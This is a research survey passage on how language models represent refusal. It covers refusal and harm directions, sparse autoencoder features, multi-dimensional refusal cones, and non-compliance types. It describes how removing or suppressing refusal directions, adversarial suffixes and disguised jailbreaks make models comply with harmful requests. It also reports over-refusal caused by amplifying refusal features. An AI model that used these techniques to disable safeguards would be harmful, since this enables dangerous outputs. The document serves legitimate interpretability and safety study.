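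A fair comparison would take both directions from the same token and vary harm and refusal independently. Chua and colleagues came close to this using activations from the reply. Their harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful replies minus the average on benign ones, which corresponds to $h$. Their refusal direction is the average on refusals minus the average on harmful replies to the same kind of request, which corresponds to $f$. In a late layer, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 in Qwen2.5 7B, so they are distinct in both models but overlap a great deal in Qwen. Both directions may also partly reflect wording, since a refusal and a harmful answer contain different text.

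The overlap also depends on layer depth. In Llama 3.1, Chua and colleagues found that the directions from the two prompt positions were closely aligned in the middle layers and far apart in the late ones. They report a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 between Qwen's prompt directions in most layers, but later in the same paper, when comparing five model families, they describe Qwen and Mistral as the more entangled ones.

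*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) keeps the token fixed, normally the one that produces the next word, and separately measures what the attention and MLP outputs add there. It tests how well each output distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and how much each changes the evidence for refusal.

Evidence also comes from moral judgment, which is related to harm but not the same. Reblitz-Richardson extracted one direction for refusing and another for judging an action wrong, both at the template token before the reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, well below the level expected by chance in so narrow a space. In Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.32, and the separation was much less certain.

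Removing the refusal direction from OLMo eliminated its refusals and changed its accuracy on moral judgments by only 0.02. In Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered this accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Llama's refusals and moral judgments therefore seem to rely on some of the same computations, even though their directions are almost at right angles.

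Harm and refusal can be represented separately and still be connected. To measure this connection, Reblitz-Richardson paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones and copied activations from one to the other. Copying only the part along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the change in the refusal signal that came from copying the full activations in OLMo, 38% in Qwen and 59% in Llama. The samples were small, with 42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen, and the experiment measured the internal refusal signal rather than actual refusals. The results suggest that harm is an important input to refusal but not the only one.

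The newer studies support the claim that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, but not that the two are cleanly separated in the same way in every model. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and warn that the two could be interleaved. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the failed replication on Llama 3.1 shows that a closely related model can behave differently.

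### Whether "belief" is the right word

Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score the model's internal "belief" about a request. They use "belief" to mean only that the activation lies closer to the average harmful example than to the average harmless one.

Being able to read harm from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model judges a request harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that harm could be read from Falcon-Mamba, a model built without attention, even on prompts chosen so that surface features gave almost no help. But the component where harm was easiest to read was not the one that controls refusal. Harm was also readable in five base Mamba models, the smallest with 130 million parameters.

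The reply inversion test gives better support for saying that the model believes a request is harmful. In that test, the harmfulness direction affects how the model answers questions about harm, and in other tests it also affects whether the model refuses. There is some reason to call a state a belief if it influences several kinds of behavior in the appropriate way.

The score's mistakes suggest that it doesn't measure what the model believes about harm. In the hate category of the OpenAI dataset, the text that Latent Guard with Qwen2 rated least harmful was an antisemitic passage. The passage probably scored low because it makes no request, and so looked unlike the harmful instructions that define the score, rather than because Qwen2 believed it was the least harmful. Adding a few examples also greatly improved the score, without any change to the chat model.

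## What sparse autoencoders show about refusal

The refusal and harmfulness directions are averages over many prompts, so each may combine several things the model represents separately. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts without comparing two sets of prompts. Researchers hoped to use it to name the parts of the refusal direction and trace a refusal to its causes in the request.

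### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a long list of numbers,

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where the function $f$ sets all but a few entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from this list:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one feature, and $d_i$ is that feature's fixed direction in the residual stream. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most of $z$ at zero.

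Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, only one feature may be active at a time, and the biases are zero. The best approximation of $x = (3, 5)$ is 5.8 times the third feature, or $(3.48, 4.64)$. The remainder, $(-0.48, 0.36)$, is the reconstruction error. Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using mostly ordinary web text. They allowed 32 features to be active at a time.

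Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the passages on which each feature is most active. A label of this kind is only a guess based on correlation. To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength from $z_i$ to some value $c$ and let the model continue. If they also add the reconstruction error back, the new activation is

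$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

This is activation addition along $d_i$, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Setting $c$ to zero removes only what this feature contributed and changes nothing at tokens where it was inactive. Directional ablation is broader, since it removes the activation's entire component along a direction, regardless of which features contributed to it.

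### Amplifying one refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make Phi-3 Mini safer without further training. They had it refuse one typical request, for a manual on making a petrol bomb, and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then amplified each feature in turn on a sample of 250 prompts. The unmodified model refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts. Only nine features raised this rate to 60% or more, and many lowered it, so a feature can be active during a refusal without promoting refusal.

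The most effective feature raised the figure to 97%, and the team tested it further at two strengths. The table gives the results as percentages and includes, for comparison, a system prompt that tells the model to be responsible. The refusal rates come from the WildGuard test set, which contains many jailbreak attempts based on role play or hypothetical scenarios. Crescendo is an automated attack that leads the model toward a harmful request over several turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

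| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Feature, moderate | Feature, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attack success | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Amplification made the model much harder to jailbreak in a single turn, but at the higher strength the model refused most safe prompts and got most of the mathematics problems wrong. The system prompt worked better against Crescendo and hardly affected accuracy.

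The lower accuracy probably arises because holding any feature high at every token produces activations that rarely occur in the model otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with the model's general abilities, but in their control experiment, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, also from the list of 52, could lower benchmark scores even more. With this feature amplified, the model also claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because they found no refusals among the answers to the benchmark questions. Reconstruction error isn't the main cause either, since running the model on the reconstruction without amplifying anything gave 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K.

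A gentler version worked better against adversarial suffixes. Slightly amplifying two refusal features reduced the success rate of suffixes optimized for this model from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by three points, but GSM8K accuracy did not fall. The drop in suffix success fits the earlier finding that suffixes work partly by suppressing the refusal direction.

### Harm features that activate refusal features

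Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features whose suppression stops refusals, because amplifying a feature doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* uses public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Testing every feature separately would take too many runs, so they estimated the effects. Let $m$ be the probability that the reply opens with the first token of a compliant answer, minus the probability that it opens with "I", as most refusals do. If a feature's strength is $z_i$ normally and $z_i'$ when the refusal direction is ablated, then its effect on $m$ is roughly

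$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

This estimate needs the slope of $m$ for each feature, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. Because the slopes change between the two states, the team averaged them over several points in between. They applied the estimate only to features whose directions were similar to the refusal direction and kept the 20 with the largest effects for each prompt.

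Suppressing these 20 features made the models comply with harmful requests, and activating them made the models refuse harmless ones. In Gemma, both parts of the search were necessary because selecting features only by similarity to the refusal direction missed the ones that mattered, and selecting them only by estimated effect picked out features for things like creativity and programming syntax.

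The team tested each set on the same prompts used to find it, so the result shows that a small causal set exists for a given prompt, not that one set works for all prompts. The search also starts from the refusal direction, so it can break that direction into parts but would miss a refusal mechanism that doesn't use it.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search separately for each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm, to distinguish harm features from refusal features. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. The team treats these shared features as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the shared features led to more compliance than suppressing a category's own features, even on requests from that category. In Llama, suppressing only the category's own features had little effect.

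The researchers then suppressed the harm features and measured how much the refusal features weakened at the end of the chat template. As a control, they repeated the test with random feature sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Features suppressed | Reduction in refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
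| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

This is evidence that features tied to particular harms help activate a common set of refusal features. A single difference-in-means vector can't show this, because it combines both kinds of feature. The result also agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that copying activations along a harm direction reproduces only part of the refusal signal. But the percentages don't measure how much of refusal depends on harm, because the team pushed the harm features below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them. The team also identified "harm" features by elimination, so some may represent something else.

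Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests with openly harmful ones without intervening on the model. They took jailbreak prompts that had worked, had GPT-4o rewrite them to be openly harmful, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the rewritten version. In the disguised version, refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama, while harm features were 49% and 10% weaker. In Llama, then, disguising a request mainly weakened the refusal features.

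A classifier experiment supports this. The team trained one classifier on Llama's full activations for plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested it on disguised requests that had succeeded. It classified 97% of them as harmful. The paper counts these as errors because the classifier was supposed to detect the absence of a refusal signal, but they are correct if the goal is to detect harm. A classifier that used only the refusal features separated the disguised requests from the plain ones much better, so those features seem to track what the model will do.

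Both autoencoders were trained on base models, although the experiments used chat models. In Gemma, the public autoencoder lost some of the refusal direction. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data.

### Features that become active when others are removed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think that refusal depends on more parts than sets of 20 features might suggest. The researchers studied the same two models and, for each of 861 harmful prompts, searched for a small set of features whose removal made the model comply. Across all prompts, these sets included 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them produced compliance on 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced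 compliance in no cases in Llama and five in Gemma.

The large gap between 110 and 2,538 may reflect differences between the autoencoders as much as differences between the models, since the two autoencoders use different methods to keep features sparse. Even autoencoders of the same design can learn different features. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features match when training starts from a different random seed. The number of "refusal features" found in a model therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

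The labels are another problem, because most of the critical features had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some about harm or violence. The team assigned Llama's features to harm categories according to the prompts that activated them, then asked three people to assign categories from the labels and sample passages. Their choices matched the team's only 13% of the time. Similarly, one of the refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found in Llama has a label about advertising and promotional content, so anyone searching for refusal features by label would have missed it.

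Prakash and colleagues also noticed that many critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which they were supposed to be critical. Removing an inactive feature subtracts nothing, but when the team removed only the other critical features, the number of prompts the model complied with fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features must have become active once the others were gone and helped to maintain the refusal. Researchers call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

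Difference-in-means can't detect such backup features, because a feature that is inactive on both harmful and harmless prompts adds nothing to either average. Directional ablation can still work even if no one has identified these features.

The evidence for backup features is weaker in Llama than it first appears. About 74% of its backup features became active on special tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so activity there can't be a response to a harmful request. Yeo and colleagues left this token out of their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, they found, uninformative. In Gemma, the backup features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity.

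However, the backup features can affect refusal. Strengthening them at the opening marker made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful, and strengthening them further made it refuse to discuss the topic. Llama never refused outright but sometimes produced a stray "no".

To find features that matter in combination, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorization machine, a classifier that also takes pairs of features into account:

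$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, z_i z_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of a single feature, and the dot product of the learned vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ is the weight of a pair. The team added features whose vectors resembled those of the critical features. In Llama, removing only the added features produced compliance in 330 of 372 cases. Removing them also greatly weakened the original critical features, so the added features probably act through the original ones. In Gemma, the same removal worked in only eight cases.

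Features ranked by an ordinary linear classifier produced compliance in only 101 cases in Llama, which the team takes as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the comparison doesn't isolate interactions, because the factorization machine's features resembled ones already known to affect refusal, while the linear classifier's were the most useful for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

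### The feature behind a refusal's first word

Models also refuse questions because they don't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared these refusals with confabulations, which are confident wrong answers. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and confabulated on 402. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

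Kazei trained a classifier to separate the activations before refusals from those before wrong answers, then used a sparse autoencoder to analyze the resulting direction. The direction contained features for official language, politeness, apology and hedging about dates, along with one feature that raises the probability of "As" and similar openings. This feature was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of the wrong answers.

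On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding the opening feature's direction just before the reply made a refusal opening the most probable first token every time, but only about 30% of the replies were refusals. In the others, the model began with "As of 2024" and then gave another wrong answer. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing any activations, led to refusal in 37% of cases. The feature therefore seems to work by determining the first word, after which the model continues as it would from any text with that opening. A test of 30 questions could have missed a modest additional effect.

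The apology feature was active before 97% of refusals, but adding its direction produced no apologetic openings in 60 replies. At the higher of the two strengths tested, 13 of 30 replies began with "There", another common refusal opening, and all eight refusals that the feature produced began that way. The feature can therefore cause some refusals, but not through the apologetic words it is labeled for.

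Difference-in-means leaves out this kind of detail. Kazei also subtracted the average activation before wrong answers from the average before refusals, and the resulting vector mixed the refusal opening with content about current events. The autoencoder separated the two, and the intervention showed that the opening feature is enough to start a refusal.

Subtracting the classifier's direction mostly turned refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. Stopping these refusals therefore did not uncover hidden knowledge in the model.

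Kazei then searched all 32,768 features for a counterpart that marks confabulation and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers tracked topics and phrasing. One, for example, responded to vocabulary about awards, a subject on which the model does badly. Kazei suggests that this model answers by default and confabulates when the fact is missing. If that is right, the model may have no internal state that distinguishes making something up from answering normally.

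The failed search is weak evidence for this, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in these activations. A confabulation signal could be in the other half, or spread over many features. The positive result is less open to this doubt, because the intervention changed the model's own activations and visibly affected its replies.

The default also seems to vary between models. According to earlier studies that Kazei cites, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline by default, and features for familiar names suppress the refusal. Llama 3.2 3B may work the same way, since it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei did not test whether refusals due to lack of knowledge use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests.

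## One direction or many

Much of the later research disputes the word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. The word can express three different claims:

- Sufficiency: removing one particular direction stops refusals, and adding it causes them.
- Uniqueness: no other direction has both effects.
- One-dimensionality: the model represents refusal along a single line, so activations can differ in how strongly they signal refusal but not in the kind of refusal they signal.

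Arditi and colleagues tested only sufficiency, which can hold even if the other two claims are false.

A toy model shows how more than one direction can control refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces $(4, 3)$, with a sum of 7, and a harmless one produces $(1, 1)$. Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the harmful activation leaves $(0, 3)$, and removing $(0, 1)$ instead leaves $(4, 0)$. Both sums are below 5, so the model answers in either case. Adding four units of either direction to the harmless activation raises its sum from 2 to 6, so the model refuses.

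The two directions are perpendicular, and each can both stop and cause refusals, as can every direction between them. For instance, removing $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(1.12, -0.84)$, which sums to 0.28. But whether this model refuses depends on only one number, the sum. Finding several such directions therefore doesn't show that a model has several mechanisms for refusal.

### Searching for a direction by gradient

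Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without averaging activations. They require a refusal direction to have two properties. The first, monotonic scaling, means adding more of the direction makes the model steadily more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, means removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behavior on harmless ones.

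Their search turns these properties into a loss, a number that is lower the better a vector $r$ satisfies them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

The first term is low if the model complies with harmful requests when $r$ is removed, and the second is low if it refuses harmless ones when $r$ is added. The third penalizes any change that removing $r$ causes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. The $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The search starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss, without changing the model's parameters.

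The search depends partly on the older method. The team used the difference-in-means direction to generate the search's target replies, removing it to produce compliance and adding it to produce refusals. The search therefore looks for other ways to produce much the same behavior.

The experiments covered seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Removing an optimized direction made the models comply with harmful requests about as often as removing the difference-in-means direction did, but with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B scored 52.8% unmodified, 48.7% without the difference-in-means direction and 51.0% without the optimized one. The paper reports that optimization reduced the error by 40% on average. "Error" must mean the drop from the unmodified model's score, which shrank from 4.1 to 1.8 points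 for Llama, rather than the share of wrong answers.

The difference-in-means vector therefore probably contains components that affect other behavior and aren't needed to stop refusals. On its own, this is weak evidence that there is more than one refusal direction, because the optimized direction could be a cleaner estimate of the same direction.

### Concept cones

To find directions that weren't near copies of one another, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at once. They required every combination

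$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

to act as a refusal direction, apart from the zero vector. The region containing these combinations is a concept cone. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. In the toy model, the directions between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ form a two-dimensional cone.

The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, though in the smaller models many directions in the larger cones removed refusal poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly at five dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest). Refusals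 were easier to cause than to stop, and most directions could cause them even in the larger cones.

Uniqueness is therefore false in all seven models. The cones are weaker evidence against one-dimensionality, since the toy model also has a cone.

The team found signs that directions within a cone differ in their effects. For each harmful prompt, they tried several directions from a cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most successful reply. With few attempts, this worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one direction removed, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts. But directions in the toy model also differ in their effects. If a harmful request produces $(6, 1)$, removing $(1, 0)$ stops the refusal but removing $(0, 1)$ does not.

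### When perpendicular directions affect each other

If each direction in a cone had its own mechanism, removing one should leave the others alone. Being perpendicular guarantees this only at the point of removal. If $r \cdot v = 0$, then

$$r \cdot \left(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\right) = r \cdot x$$

so removing a unit vector $v$ doesn't change the component along $r$. Later layers, however, compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can differ along $r$.

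For example, let $r = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1, 0)$, and suppose a layer adds twice the activation's first entry to its second. It turns $(1, 0, 2)$ into $(1, 2, 2)$, which has a cosine similarity of 2/3 with $v$. If $r$ is removed first, the layer receives $(0, 0, 2)$ and adds nothing, so removing $r$ also reduces the similarity with $v$ to zero.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

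$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $\mu$ is removed throughout the model. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how closely the activation lines up with the other.

The team changed the search to penalize violations of this condition. They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-in-means and of one another, and removing each one stopped more refusals than removing a random vector. Each additional direction was less effective than the last. The team also trained adversarial suffixes to suppress the first of these directions, and the model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed the direction itself. Removing the difference-in-means produced compliance rates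 of 53% to 80% across the seven models.

The suffixes were trained explicitly to suppress the model's activity along an independent direction, so they show that text can change this activity, but not that ordinary prompts do.

Removing an independent direction can stop a refusal while the activation stays about as closely aligned with the difference-in-means as before, so this alignment alone isn't enough to make the model refuse. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 7B complied with some jailbreaks despite moderate to high activity along its refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues go further and say their results confirm that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. That is less certain, because two independent directions could still feed into one later decision, as the two entries do in the toy model. The team acknowledges that training all the directions on the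 same target replies may have limited how distinct they could be.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) report in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that removing several directions at once can remove more refusal than removing one. Young cautions that a multi-dimensional representation of refusal doesn't mean several directions have to be removed. It is unclear whether different methods find the same dimensions. Winninger (2026) presents a faster way to find them in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* but leaves this question to future work.

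### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Chat models also decline harmless requests, sometimes because they lack the required ability or need more information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues included such cases in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compares 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each kind, they computed the difference-in-means from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

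The resulting directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error doesn't explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. Subject matter probably doesn't fully explain them either, since each kind covers many subjects.

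The table orders the kinds by how similar their directions in Gemma are to the direction for help with crimes. The last three columns give the percentage of 47 prompts of each kind that a model still refused after the researchers removed a single direction derived from safety refusals.

| Kind of request | Similarity to crime direction | Still refused, Gemma | Still refused, Llama | Still refused, Qwen |
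|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Other safety concerns | 0.89 | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| General unsafe requests | 0.73 | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.72 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Indeterminate (too ambiguous to answer) | 0.57 | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Unsupported (beyond the model's abilities) | 0.48 | 45 | 38 | 28 |
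| Humanizing (treating the model as a person) | 0.41 | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete (missing information) | 0.40 | 34 | 11 | 15 |

Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused many requests of the last four kinds. Joad and colleagues put this residual refusal at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which fits Gemma well but is too high for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen. The Gemma figures are also the most reliable, because the team chose prompts that Gemma had refused before the removal and reused them for the other two models, which might have answered some of them even with the direction intact.

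The claim that one direction is sufficient therefore holds fairly well for safety refusals but not for non-compliance in general. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that removing a single direction was enough to suppress refusals triggered by safety training, but that removing the dimensions associated with those refusals had little effect on other kinds of refusal.

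Adding the directions gave a more uniform result. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. At the main strength tested, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The team concludes that all the directions act as the same "control knob".

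Such high refusal rates are a poor test of this idea, because a model that refuses nearly everything looks the same whatever the cause. Lower strengths are more informative. At one, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts with the direction for incomplete requests and 100% with the direction for crimes.

The directions seem to differ mostly in how much strength they need to produce the same effect. The crime direction at one strength and the humanizing direction at twice that strength both made the model refuse 66% of harmless requests, along with 98% and 100% of harmful ones, respectively. So the directions share much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates close to their starting value of 50%.

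The directions also changed the reason Gemma gave for refusing. With the humanizing direction added, every refusal in a sample of 25 harmful requests cited the model's nature or inabilities. For example, when asked about stealing from an elderly woman, Gemma answered that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for general unsafe requests, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, where the humanizing direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

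Another experiment suggests that the directions track the type of refusal as well as the subject. Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts as requests on the same subjects that were beyond the model's abilities, and extracted a new direction. Adding it to Gemma raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the five other rewritings had no such effect.

A single direction therefore does not capture everything the model represents when it refuses. Activations also carry information about the type of refusal, and changing that information affects the reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports this with sparse autoencoder features in the same Gemma model, where one group of features induced refusals on safety grounds and another induced deflections about the model itself.

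Over-refusal may involve another direction. Joad and colleagues call their XSTest category "over-refusal", but their appendix says it compares the test's unsafe and safe prompts. When they instead compared refused harmless requests with answered ones, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations vary along more dimensions for refused harmless requests than for refused harmful ones, but this measure includes variation that has no effect on refusal.

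### How different directions could share a core

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have similar effects when added. For each kind of request, they listed the 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features that were most characteristic of refused prompts. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. The others were specific to certain kinds of request, such as requests to transcribe audio. They conclude that the shared features control whether the model refuses, while the more specialized ones affect how it refuses.

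The overlap probably overstates the size of this core. Ten of the 11 lists used the same collection of harmless prompts for comparison, so any feature unusually rare in that collection could appear on all ten. Lists of 1,000 features may also include many that hardly distinguish refused from answered prompts. The better evidence is that adding the average direction of the ten highest-ranked features for each kind reproduced the usual trade-off, while random features had much weaker effects.

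A simple geometric example shows how a shared core could explain the other results. If the first entry of an activation is the core and the other two are specific to safety and inability, the two refusal directions are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is typical of the values in Gemma. Adding either direction raises the core by the same amount.

Removing the safety direction from $(1, 1, 0)$ leaves nothing, but removing it from $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, which keeps half the core. A model could therefore have one shared control and still refuse many non-safety requests after someone removes the safety direction.

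This doesn't explain all of the removal results. Joad and colleagues also removed each of the 11 directions separately and tested the effect on the same set of harmful and other declined requests. In Gemma, no single removal stopped more than 14.1% of the refusals, and removing the direction for general unsafe requests stopped only 1.8%. Adding most of these vectors can cause refusals in Gemma, but removing any one of them stops few, so most aren't refusal directions in the full sense.

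The paper reports much better results for one direction drawn from a mixture of all 11 kinds, which stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. It presents this as evidence of a shared core. But the appendix gives averages of only 35% to 46% for an even mixture. The higher figures match those for other selections of prompts, which in Qwen's case came from a single dataset. The evidence from removal is weaker than the main text suggests.

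### A dominant direction and smaller ones

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied which dimensions safety training changes by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and comparing its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted a matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that $Wx + b$ best predicts the new activation from the old activation $x$. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes how the change depends on the activation.

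Singular value decomposition breaks $W - I$ into perpendicular directions, ordered by the size of the change associated with each. With $\sigma_i$ for these sizes, the effective rank is the smallest number $k$ of directions that account for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \tau$$

If the sizes are 3 and 1, the first direction accounts for $9/10$ of the sum of the squared sizes, so the effective rank is 1 at a 90% threshold and 2 at a 95% threshold.

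After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the early layers, rose through the middle of the network and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, it was still rising at the last layer. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the layer and the training method, as well as on the threshold.

In later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as well as the usual refusal direction, and removing it left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. Several smaller directions corresponded to features of the jailbreaks. One, which responded to words that set up a fictional scenario, tended to reduce later activity along the largest direction. Another, which responded to mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-playing jailbreaks, tended to increase that activity.

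A third direction responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with a demand that the model begin its reply agreeably. Removing this direction made the model stop refusing jailbreaks of that type but did not affect its refusal of other types. So a small direction can strongly affect whether a model refuses particular prompts, even when a dominant direction governs refusal overall.

The experiment may not describe how the model originally learned to refuse. Llama 3.1 was already a safety-trained chat model, and Pan and colleagues measured only what further training changed. They also built the training set from several known types of jailbreak, which may be why they found directions specific to those types.

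### Whether many representations feed one control

These results suggest that models may represent many reasons to refuse, all of which feed into one quantity that determines whether they refuse. This would reconcile the two sides. Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing features for particular harms weakens a shared set of refusal features, which fits this idea. Pan and colleagues' smaller directions fit it too.

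*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares safety refusals with refusals due to missing knowledge, which Kazei had not tested. It reports that adding the direction for either kind generally increases refusals, though by very different amounts in different model families. In one example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made the model give missing knowledge as its reason for refusing, and adding the part specific to safety refusals made it give harm as the reason.

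*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) proposes a similar structure for models that accept several types of input. Its refusal vectors for seven input types, some single and some combined, lie mostly in two dimensions. The paper interprets these dimensions as a shared refusal direction and a bias that depends on the input type.

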